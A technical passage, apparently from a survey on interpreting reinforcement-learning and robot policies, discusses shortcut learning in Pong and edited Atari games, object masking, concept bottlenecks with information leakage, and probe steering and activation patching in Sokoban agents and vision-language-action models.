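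Saliency maps had not revealed the shortcut. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected from an agent that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent. These maps may have been accurate, though *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* takes them as a reason to doubt that saliency maps are faithful. The toy policy $0.2b+0.8e$ depends on both objects too, so a correct map would highlight both. A real agent might also use the ball for something else, such as timing a shot off the end of its paddle, which is hard for the opponent to return. As with the score display in Amidar, the map can't show what the agent uses an object for.

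To correct the SCoBot, the researchers deleted the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again.

| Agent | Score in normal Pong | With the opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 16.4 | level of random play |
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | still plays successfully |

Random play scores −20.7 in normal Pong. The shortcut was not visible in the normal scores, and removing it did not hurt performance. But the correction depended on a person deciding that the agent didn't need to know where the opponent is, which is not obvious. A strong player might want that information to aim away from the opponent, and this agent can never learn to do that. It wins with steep shots that are hard to return from any position.

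The researchers also tried a gentler correction, an extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, and report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. In the toy game this reward would change nothing, because an agent that follows the perfect opponent earns all of it. In real Pong the opponent lags slightly behind the ball, so following the ball earns slightly more than following the opponent.

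### Edited Atari games

HackAtari applies the same kind of test to other games. The table shows some of its results for PPO agents and for people who had practised only on the original game. The third column of scores is a control, taken from agents trained on the edited game.

| Edit | PPO, original game | Same agents, edited game | PPO trained on the edited game | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
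| Pong: lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In the first four rows, agents can learn the edited game about as well as the original or better, so difficulty does not explain the drop. This is not true of the last two rows. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but agents typically earn their points by punching monkeys on the bottom floor. Removing the monkeys removes those points, and even agents trained on the edited game score nothing. The zero therefore shows that the agents never learned to climb, not that their movements depended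 on seeing a monkey.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to more than 224 edits of 33 games and compared six learning algorithms with 128 people. The edits were meant to make a game easier or leave it equally hard. People improved on 13 of 15 edited games, while the agents' scores fell on most of them. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopping every car raised people's average score from 17.7 to 35.8 but lowered the PPO agents' score from 31 to 8.

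Some of their edits change a single property of one or two objects, which makes the results easier to interpret. Painting all the bricks in Breakout red left the PPO agents' score about the same (391 before, 413 after). Painting the paddle and ball red reduced it to 4. These agents receive greyscale images, so recolouring changed only the brightness of their input. In Space Invaders, moving the shields one pixel to the right cut the score of DQN, an older algorithm, from 4,173 to 1,314, but the PPO agents' score did not fall.

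The lazy enemy also affected some algorithms more than others. Five of the six scored between −13 and −18, including some that had scored 19 or 20 in normal Pong, while IMPALA only dropped from 9 to 6. So not every agent learns the shortcut, though it is unclear whether IMPALA avoided it because of its algorithm, its different network or something else. PPO lost 85% of its lead over random play and IMPALA lost 10%, while people's lead grew by 55%. Even so, most of the agents scored about as badly as people on the lazy version, because the human gain was only three points, from −15.2 to −12.2, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

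Giving an agent objects instead of pixels helps with only some of these edits. Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes had little effect on object-based agents, and that SCoBots lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Changes to objects' movement or position still caused large drops for most object-based agents. This is unsurprising, because a policy given a list of objects can still rely on the wrong one, such as the opponent's paddle.

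### Hiding whole objects during training

The SCoBot correction required someone to first identify the object the policy wrongly relied on. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) avoids this step by hiding objects at random while a policy learns from demonstrations. Its method, OREO, was among those compared with gaze training in confounded Atari games.

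OREO has no list of objects, so it finds a substitute. It first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a codebook of 512, and to reconstruct the image from them. Parts of the image that look alike tend to get the same code, so a code can roughly stand for a kind of object. When the policy is then trained, OREO switches each code off with probability 0.5 and blanks out the features at every location that has that code. The loss is

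$$\mathcal L=-\log \pi\big(a\mid f(s)\odot M\big),$$

where $f(s)$ is the grid of features, $M$ is the random mask, and $a$ is the expert's action. The policy has to predict this action from whatever remains visible. Ordinary dropout hides single features at random, and a related method, DropBlock, hides random square blocks. Either can leave part of a spurious cue showing, whereas OREO tends to hide the whole thing.

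On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO scored highest of eight methods in 15 games. Its mean score was 105.6%, on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, compared with 73.2% for plain cloning and 91.7% for DropBlock. The medians were much closer, at 51.2% for OREO, 44.1% for plain cloning and 49.8% for DropBlock, so a few games account for much of OREO's advantage over DropBlock. OREO scored higher than plain cloning in Pong (14.2 against 3.2) but lower in Asterix (181 against 292).

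The table gives success rates in CARLA, each averaged over four training runs with 150 demonstrations.

| Task | Plain cloning | Dropout | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0% | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Navigation | 16.9% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% |

OREO is clearly better than plain cloning, but its lead over dropout in navigation is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 10 points for both methods).

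OREO is designed to make the policy use every object that helps to predict the action, so that no single one matters too much. Methods such as SGQN and gaze training instead select a few regions. If the selection is right, the policy can stop using the spurious cue altogether, but if it is wrong, the policy may come to rely on that cue alone.

The toy game shows what this bet can achieve. Suppose training hides the ball and the paddle independently, each half of the time, counts a hidden object as 0, and doubles the visible ones to compensate. If the two weights sum to one, the expected squared error is

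$$(w_b^2+w_e^2)\,\mathbb E[b^2],$$

which is smallest at $w_b=w_e=0.5$. In the match with $b=0.9$ and $e=0.3$, this policy aims at 0.6 and misses by 0.3, compared with 0.48 for the original policy. OREO's bet therefore limits the damage without removing it. It works better when there are many good cues and few spurious ones, since ten equally predictive objects would get a weight of 0.1 each. An object that doesn't help to predict the action would get no weight, so relying on objects evenly doesn't mean relying on irrelevant ones.

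This may explain why gaze training did better than OREO in the Atari games with an added cue but no better in the normal ones. When a person doesn't look at the spurious cue, a method that uses their gaze can reduce the cue's weight further than spreading weight evenly across objects does.

### Objections to objects as variables

A person or a detector has to list the objects first, and an object missing from the list can't receive a score. The SCoBots in these experiments got their lists from the games' memory, which is almost error-free. When the researchers simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, versions of the agent with a neural network in place of the tree still learned about as well in eight of nine games. Training can therefore tolerate some detection errors, but attribution can still miss a whole category, such as shadows. OREO's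 codes need no labels, but both Pong paddles get the same or similar codes, so OREO would have trouble hiding the opponent's paddle without also hiding the player's. A partial remedy is to keep the listed objects fixed, change everything else, such as the background, and treat the list as incomplete if the action changes.

Policies also use relations between objects, which testing one object at a time can miss. Suppose a Pong policy moves its paddle by $e-p$, where $p$ is the paddle's current height. Raising $e$ by 0.1 changes the movement by 0.1, and raising $p$ by 0.1 changes it by −0.1. These two tests alone suggest that the policy depends on two separate things. Raising both by 0.1 leaves the movement unchanged, which shows that only the difference matters. Checking whether the relation is among the policy's inputs is not enough, because a neural network can compute it. Leaving relations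 out of the inputs harmed the SCoBots' decision trees in six of nine games, but the neural versions in only one.

An absence is harder to test by masking because there is no object to mask. An experimenter can instead edit the objects around it, for example by filling the tunnel in Breakout with bricks or opening another one elsewhere. Mazes are similar. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* concedes that its object lists do not capture mazes well, but HackAtari showed that the agents depended on the layout by swapping one maze for another.

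The most serious difficulty is that moving one object can change several facts at once. Moving the opponent's paddle up changes its distance from the ball, its distance from the agent's paddle and its chance of returning the next shot. Atrey and colleagues would call this a fat-handed edit if the question is about only one of these facts. A single edit can't separate them, but a set of edits often can. For example, moving both paddles up together changes each one's distance from the ball but not the distance between them.

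The tests on convolutional Pong agents ran in a closed loop, which makes them even harder to interpret. They are strong evidence that most of these agents need the opponent to move with the ball, but they don't show how much weight the agents give to each object. Measuring that would require freezing the game at many moments, moving the ball and the opponent's paddle separately by the same amount, and comparing the changes in the agent's next action.

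## Attribution to learned factors and named concepts

A list of objects can leave out things a policy depends on, such as an empty space or whether a cup is already full. Researchers have therefore tried two other kinds of abstract variable, learned factors and named concepts. A learned factor is one of the numbers that a network trained without labels uses to summarise an image, so nobody knows in advance what it stands for. People choose a named concept before training and can state its meaning, such as "the bread is inside the microwave".

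### Searching for the right factors

Learned factors are the basis of the remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed for causal confusion. Demonstrations can't settle which factors caused the expert's actions, so the method learns a policy for every possible answer and then tries them out:

1. An encoder turns the image into $n$ factors. For Atari games, this is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers from which it can redraw the image.
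2. In training, a random mask $G$ of ones and zeros hides about half of the factors by setting them to zero. The policy receives the remaining factors and the mask, and learns to predict the expert's action.
3. After training, the method picks a mask, plays an episode with it and records the return. A linear regression then estimates how much each factor helps or hurts, and the method favours helpful factors when it picks the next mask. At the end it keeps the most promising mask.

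The policy from the second step is

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big),$$

where $X$ is the list of factors. Because the network also receives $G$, it can tell a hidden factor from one that happens to be zero, and can learn a different rule for each mask. With 30 factors there are about a billion masks, but the regression has only 31 unknowns.

Suppose the factors in the toy game are the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, and the opponent lags behind the ball. Say the policy scores 1 with only the ball visible, 0.5 with both visible, and 0 otherwise. If the search tries all four masks equally often, the regression gives the ball a weight of 0.75 and the paddle −0.25, so the search hides the paddle. Against a perfect opponent, either object is enough to score 1, so both get a weight of 0.5 and the search keeps both. The search can reject a cue only if the cue fails during the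 search, as the previous action printed on an Atari screen does. Once the policy is playing, the screen shows the policy's own last action instead of the expert's.

The table gives scores from de Haan and colleagues' preprint, with 1,000 episodes of search per game. All four policies act on the encoder's factors.

| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
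| Previous action added | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Previous action added, trained with masks, nothing hidden in use | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Previous action added, best mask found | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

The search recovers nearly all of the loss in Pong and about half in Enduro. In UpNDown it does better than the policy with the ordinary screen, perhaps because it also hides other harmful factors. The third row shows that training with random masks is not enough in two of the games.

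De Haan and colleagues also checked what the Pong mask had hidden by replacing the hidden factors with random values and having the autoencoder redraw the screen. The ball and paddles stayed the same, but the printed number changed. With a random mask of the same size, the ball and paddles changed too.

A second version of the search queries the expert instead of playing for reward. It collects the situations in which the masked policies disagree most, queries the expert for the right action in each, and favours masks whose policies agree with the answers. In two simple control tasks, this needed far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert for corrections. It did not work on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suggest this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

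The regression weights are a kind of attribution, but they measure something different from the attributions in earlier sections. Each masked policy has learned to act without the hidden factors, so a weight shows whether a policy performs better with access to a factor, not how much a finished policy relies on it.

### Factors that mix several causes

Masking works only if the harmful information is encoded in separate factors. Suppose the encoder describes the toy game by $x_1=b+e$ and $x_2=b-e$. Then no mask isolates the ball. Keeping only $x_1$ gives a policy that aims at $x_1/2$ and so weights the ball and the paddle equally. Keeping only $x_2$ gives the policy no information to learn from, since $x_2$ is always zero in training. Keeping both would allow the right answer, $(x_1+x_2)/2=b$, but nothing in training leads the network to learn it.

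Factors that each describe one thing are called disentangled. De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, to test whether the method needs disentangled factors. Mixing the three inputs with a random rotation lowered the score from −137 to −145 when the search used 30 episodes of play, and from −140 to −165 when it used 20 expert queries.

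*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* argues that disentangled factors are unnecessary. Its proof treats the observation and the expert's action as variables in a causal graph, with arrows from some of the observation's dimensions to the action. By a known theorem, the function producing a variable is well defined as long as the variable has no arrow to itself. The action at one moment does not cause itself, so the function producing it is well defined however the observation's dimensions affect one another.

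The proof is correct but doesn't remove the difficulty. It shows that the action is a definite function of its causes, but not that the demonstrations reveal which dimensions are causes or that each dimension describes only one thing. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the expert's rule is well defined, but masking still can't find the ball.

The paper's method, Causal-ACT, adds random masks to ACT, the imitation policy that Chavan and colleagues tested with distractors. The masks cover the features of an ordinary image network, and a search over 50 episodes chooses the final one. The task is to pass a red cube between the two arms of a simulated ALOHA robot. Six other cubes were always in the same places during training, and the test removed them. Plain ACT's success fell from 89% with the extra cubes to 23% without them, while Causal-ACT's fell from 96% to 82%. (The text of the paper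 gives 88% for the last figure, but in its tables that is how often the robot touched the cube.)

| Policy | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, trained with varied extra cubes | 34% to 91% |
| Causal-ACT, nothing hidden | 2% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, mask from the search | 82% |

Each figure is an average over three trained policies, each run for 50 trials. The range in the second row depends on how often the training scenes had only a few extra cubes. The best of these policies beat Causal-ACT, but they needed new demonstrations.

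The improvement is large, but it is doubtful that the search identified the causes of the expert's actions. The image network produces 153,600 features, and 50 episodes are too few to determine that many regression weights. A typical mask also keeps about half of the 512 features at every location, so it doesn't hide the extra cubes. A random mask gives about 40% of the gain, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from training the policy to cope with missing information, as in OREO. The search may only have found a mask that happens to work well. The 2% is weak evidence that the hidden features were harmful, because the network was almost certainly never trained with a mask that hid much less than half of the features.

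### Concept bottlenecks

With named concepts, there is no need to guess afterwards what a variable means. A concept bottleneck is a policy in two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the observation into values for a fixed list of concepts, and a second part chooses the action from those values alone:

$$a=\pi\big(g(o)\big),\qquad g(o)=(c_1,\dots,c_k).$$

Koh and colleagues introduced the design for image classifiers in 2020, and the SCoBots that exposed the Pong shortcut are a version of it for games. The design helps with attribution because one can override a concept without editing the image. To intervene on $c_i$, one changes its value, keeps the other concepts fixed and reruns the second part.

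*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this on recordings of a real robot. The system chooses the robot's next skill, such as opening a microwave. A language model proposed the concepts, people reviewed them, and a vision-language model labelled each training image yes or no for each concept. A decision tree then learned to choose skills from the predicted concept values. In one case the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree chose to open the door. The predicted value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting the value to 1 made the tree correctly choose to close the door.

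This is a single example, but the system also chose skills fairly well. When it also had the previous step's concepts, it completed on average 85% of a bread-heating task and 37% of a harder coffee-making task before its first wrong choice. A linear rule using the same concepts completed 80% and 18%.

An override tests only the second part of the policy. Suppose a bottleneck for the toy game has the concept "the ball is in the upper half", and the predictor computes it from the position of the opponent's paddle. The prediction is always right in training. Overriding the concept changes the aim, as it should, but doesn't reveal that the policy is following the paddle. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the general point that accurate concept predictions do not guarantee that the concepts have their intended meaning. Finding this fault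 requires moving the paddle in the image and checking whether the concept's value changes.

### Why a common concept can matter little

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) carried out many more overrides on agents that play Go on a 7 by 7 board. Prism's concepts are learned categories without names. The method sorts a trained agent's internal features for many positions into 64 clusters, then trains a new policy with a bottleneck, so that the policy receives only the number of the current cluster.

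Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the concept in each with five alternatives in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 overrides. Some dependence on the concept is expected, because the policy receives nothing else about the position apart from a rule against illegal moves. The figure measures how often different concepts lead to different moves. The reported p-value of $8.6\times10^{-86}$ appears to come from a test against a rate of 50%, but a policy that ignored the concept would have a rate of zero.

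The rate also depends on the alternatives tested. Prism's overrides can assign a position to a cluster that looks nothing like it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead weights each override of a classifier's concepts by how probable the new values are, given the model's predictions. The resulting measure, "responsiveness", is a better guide to which concepts a person should check.

In a separate experiment, Pravetz measured how much each concept contributes to winning by replacing the policy's move with a random legal one whenever that concept was active. Pravetz played 500 games for each concept against GnuGo, a standard Go program that the policy normally beat in every game.

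| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate after removal | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 points |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 points |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 points |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 points |

The most common concept, C47, matters much less than C16, which is active half as often. The effect of removing a concept depends on how often it is active and how much a random move hurts in those positions. If the policy makes 20 moves per game, C16 is active for about three of them and C47 for between six and seven. If each random move also has a fixed chance, for a given concept, of losing a game the policy would otherwise win, the drop to 51.8% when C16 is removed implies a chance of about 19% per move. The chance for C47 is about 1.5% per move. Perhaps C47 covers positions where many moves are good enough or the game is already decided, but the experiment doesn't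 show which.

It's also unclear what these results mean for Go. Another agent in the paper assigned every position to the same concept, so its bottleneck policy could not respond to the board, but it still won 98% of its games against GnuGo. Clustering the same features again from a different random start also produced noticeably different groups, so C16 may have no exact counterpart in another run.

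The method failed in Breakout, where the score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as for random play. Pravetz attributes this to the clusters grouping frames that look alike but require opposite moves, depending on the ball's direction.

### Choosing concepts by the decisions they separate

The Breakout failure suggests a rule for choosing concepts. A bottleneck policy has to treat two situations alike if all their concept values are the same, so situations that share their values should call for the same decision. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this rule into a method for choosing $k$ yes-or-no concepts from a longer list. They measure how different two states are by the largest gap between their Q-values:

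$$D_{s,s'}=\max_a\big|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)\big|.$$

The abstraction error of a set of concepts is the largest such gap between two states that the concepts fail to distinguish:

$$\epsilon(g)=\max_{s,s':\,g(s)=g(s')}D_{s,s'}.$$

Suppose a robot can either heat or open a closed microwave. With the bread inside, heating is worth 10 and opening 6. With the bread still on the counter, heating is worth 2 and opening 9. The value of heating differs by 8 between the two states and the value of opening by 3, so a set of concepts that can't tell the states apart has an error of at least 8. Leaving out the colour of the plate would add no error if the values don't depend on it.

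The guarantee limits how much return a policy can lose by acting on the concepts alone. If $V^{*}$ is the best possible expected return and $V_g$ the expected return of the best policy that uses the concepts, then in every state

$$V^{*}(s)-V_g(s)\le\frac{2\,\epsilon(g)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the error is zero, the concepts lose nothing. Otherwise the bound is usually very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound only says something if $\epsilon$ is below 0.005. It also asks for more than the same decision. If heating and opening are worth 10 and 6 in one state and 5 and 1 in another, heating is right in both, but the gap is 5.

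In practice, Raman and colleagues first train an ordinary policy and estimate its Q-values. Their algorithm, DRS, then chooses the concepts that leave the smallest total gap between states they fail to distinguish. Where possible, the concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states with different best actions. Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version of DRS finds the smallest possible abstraction error, but it did worse in one of two test environments, and the main experiments don't use it. The bound above still applies to whatever concepts DRS chooses, but the version used in the main experiments isn't proven to choose the best ones.

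With a quarter of the available concepts and perfect concept values, DRS beat three simpler selection methods in four of five environments. Policies using its concepts got 159% more reward than the best alternative in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, but only 5% more in the Atari game Boxing. In a small maze with a locked door, DRS chose concepts for the direction the agent faces, while two of the simpler methods did not. Raman and colleagues also weakened the concept predictors and then corrected a random half of the concepts during use. The DRS policies again did best, by 87% in the maze but by only 0.5% in Boxing.

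"Decision-relevant" here means relevant in the environment the Q-values came from. Against a perfect opponent in Pong, "the opponent's paddle is high" and "the ball is high" have the same abstraction error, so that error gives no basis for choosing the ball over the paddle.

### Whose concepts are on the list

A list of concepts brings back the human assumptions that made relevance maps doubtful. DRS has this problem because it can only choose from concepts that someone has already written down. Wen and colleagues used a language model to write the list, which mostly changes where the assumptions come from. They acknowledge that a fixed set of concepts and skills may limit their method in more open-ended tasks.

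A list of concepts restricts a policy less than a relevance map does. A map that leaves out the shadow of a surgical needle discourages the policy from using it. A predictor for the concept "the needle touches the retina" can use the shadow, the needle or both. The person who writes the list has to decide what information the policy needs, without specifying which parts of the image it should use.

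Comparing the bottleneck with an unrestricted policy also tests whether the list of concepts is long enough. Prism's bottleneck passed this test in Go, with a win rate of 99.1% compared with 98.5% for the original agent, but failed in Breakout. Passing shows only that the concepts are sufficient under the conditions tested.

### Information that leaks through the bottleneck

A bottleneck can also pass on more than its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where the model's value for a concept, $\hat C$, carries more information about the correct output $Y$ than the true concept $C$ does:

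$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y).$$

Leakage can occur when a concept's value is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose a toy policy has only the concept "the ball is in the upper half", and its predictor learns to output the ball's exact height. The concept is always right when rounded to yes or no, and the policy plays perfectly by aiming at the unrounded number. If the ball is at 0.6 and a person corrects the value to 1, the true answer, the policy aims at 1 and misses. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that correcting the concepts of a leaking model can lower its accuracy. Overriding the value in such a model still shows that the action depends on the number, but the number no longer represents the concept it is named after.

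Some of the policies above are open to this problem. Raman and colleagues pass on their predictors' raw, unrounded scores, and say they do so to preserve information. But they train the predictors before the policy, so training does not reward hiding task information in the scores. Wen and colleagues train their concept layer partly to predict the right skill, which does reward hiding task information there.

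The simplest response to leakage is to round every concept value to yes or no, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc bottleneck. Rounding makes the policy less accurate when the list of concepts is short. If the toy policy knows only "upper half" or "lower half", the best it can do is aim at 0.75 or 0.25, and it can miss the ball by up to 0.25. More concepts would reduce the error, so strong leakage may be a sign that the list leaves out something the task needs.

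*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage directly by retraining image classifiers with each image's concept labels swapped for those of another image. A classifier that predicts from the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The test revealed strong leakage in one existing design that passes on continuous values. The same test would work for a policy. It complements overriding, because a strong response to overrides is consistent with less information bypassing the concepts but does not measure leakage directly (*Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, 2025).

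Unnamed concepts have no stated meaning to check against, so these tests don't settle what the concepts contain. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Escaping Local Views*, which studies teams of agents, that such concepts can drift into arbitrary codes. They train a decoder to reconstruct each agent's observation from its concepts. This keeps information about the observation in the concepts, but each concept can still mix several things, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do in the toy game. De Haan and colleagues' check in Pong is more informative because they change some factors and redraw the screen, which lets a person see what the factors control.

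## Attribution to features inside the network

A concept bottleneck is a layer designed to have readable variables. An ordinary policy has no such layer, so researchers search its activations, the numbers it computes between image and action. Their main tools are probes, activation patching, steering and sparse autoencoders. Probes only detect information, so researchers combine them with interventions on the activations.

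### Reading and overwriting activations

Suppose the toy policy computes three internal values, $h_1=b$ for the ball, $h_2=e$ for the opponent's paddle and $h_3$ for the score on the screen, and then aims at $0.2h_1+0.8h_2$. A linear probe, which predicts a fact from a weighted sum of activations, can read the score perfectly from $h_3$, although the score has no effect on the aim. Since $b=e$ throughout training, a probe for the ball's height can be perfectly accurate there even if it reads $h_2$ instead of $h_1$, so its accuracy doesn't show which value represents the ball.

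Activation patching copies internal values from one run, the source, into another. For example, suppose the source run has $b=e=0.9$ and the other run has $b=e=0.5$. Copying only $h_1$ moves the second run's aim from 0.5 to 0.58, copying only $h_2$ moves it to 0.82, and copying only $h_3$ doesn't change it. This recovers the policy's weights without editing the image.

Copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ moves the aim to 0.9, the same as in the source run. This would happen even in a policy that follows only the ball, because the output depends only on these two values. Patching everything the action depends on always reproduces the source action, so it gives no information about how the policy computes that action.

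### Changing a Sokoban agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and then interventions to test whether a Sokoban-playing agent plans ahead. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. It learned by reinforcement learning and has no explicit model of the game to search. It receives the grid as symbols instead of pixels, and each of its three recurrent layers keeps 32 numbers for every square.

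Bush and colleagues probed each square for two concepts, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The value of each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both concepts concern the future, so no object on the current board corresponds to them. Probes that received only a square's 32 numbers predicted both concepts far better than probes trained on the raw grid. Across the board, the predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, as expected if it was still working on a plan.

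To alter the plan, the researchers added the probes' own weight vectors to the activations:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+\alpha\,w_k.$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 numbers for square $(x,y)$, $w_k$ is the probe's vector for the value $k$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it doesn't normally take. The table gives success rates for $\alpha=1$ over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes or five random vectors of similar size.

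| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some must have worked well. Apparently, almost any disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it. The trained vectors did much better, which shows that their content matters too.

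Success also depended on $\alpha$, with intermediate strengths working best. A weak vector hardly changes the plan, and a strong one pushes the activations outside the range the network learned to handle. Marking more squares of the long route helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones. An intervention's failure at a single strength is therefore poor evidence that the agent ignores the concept.

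The most convincing test made the agent play better, since a disturbance can easily make an agent take a detour but is much less likely to make it solve a puzzle. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box. The agent failed all of them unless it had extra time before moving. Adding the vectors for the right plan let it solve levels without the extra time. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, marking the agent's own route worked well, but marking the box's route did no better than random vectors.

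### Replaying one task in another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, applied patching to whole episodes of robot behaviour. They recorded a VLA's activations during a successful run of one task, then gave the robot a different scene and instruction and overwrote the model's activations with the recorded ones, step by step. They reasoned that if the activations represent the task, the robot should use the new scene to decide where to move, and if they hold a memorised movement, it should repeat the original path.

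In the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, draws on the backbone to produce the next 50 movements. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers. By their measure, $\pi_{0.5}$ then followed the source task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. It completed the task in its instruction in only 2.6%.

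| Model | Episodes | Followed source, near-ties left out | Followed source, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The measure is whether the robot's actions are closer in direction to those of the source run or to those of a normal run of the instructed task. For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column uses the gripper's velocity instead and covers somewhat fewer episodes. SmolVLA's 52.1% matches the average of two injections, 78.6% for its action expert and 25.6% for its backbone, so 78.6% is the fairer figure to compare with the 99.6%.

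The "followed the source" measure is also limited, because it evidently reflects the general direction of movement more than the path. When Grant and colleagues injected the recorded steps in shuffled order, $\pi_{0.5}$ still counted as following the source in 87% of episodes in one test and 70% to 83% in another. They also compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 episodes, and 87% were closer to the source run. Random vectors of the same size gave between 45% and 50% on the direction measure, about what aimless movement would produce, so the content of the recorded activations matters.

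They repeated the experiment with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a physical arm. When they injected activations from a block-stacking run while the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it carried out the plush-toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and the other eight went wrong only after the arm failed to grasp the toy. Without injection or with random vectors, it performed the source task in 1 of 97 trials. They then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recorded run. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it grasped nothing or picked up whichever block was there.

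Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs". On this account, the model uses the scene to select a stored movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace. This would explain why these models often fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres.

### Whether the policy has memorised coordinates

The injection can't establish this, because overwriting the expert's last layers is like copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together in the toy policy. The expert produces an action by flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an action. An appendix to the paper derives what happens when the last layers are fixed:

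$$a=a_{\text{source}}+(\varepsilon_{\text{new}}-\varepsilon_{\text{source}}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the starting noise. If both runs start from the same noise, the result is exactly the source action, and Grant and colleagues confirmed this. On the physical arm they did reuse the noise, so the arm was playing back recorded actions, and the camera image could not influence them. A policy that located every object perfectly would also have reached for the old position under this injection. In the simulations they drew fresh noise each time, which made the replay less exact but no more responsive to the scene.

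The same problem affects their other tests. Fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ on a tenth of the data left the rate at 54 of 54 episodes, but almost any policy would give that result. They also predict that more diverse training data should weaken the effect, but this injection could hardly detect such a change.

Partial injection is less informative than it first appears. With an equal mix of live and recorded activations, 34 of 35 episodes followed the source, compared with 4 of 35 when the recorded share was a quarter. The mixing happens at both layers, and the second layer carries forward much of what it receives from the first. If each layer mixes in a share $\alpha$ of the recording, the recording's final share is roughly $1-(1-\alpha)^2$, which is 44% for $\alpha=0.25$ and 75% for $\alpha=0.5$. The behaviour therefore changes at about the point where the recording starts to outweigh the live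 activations.

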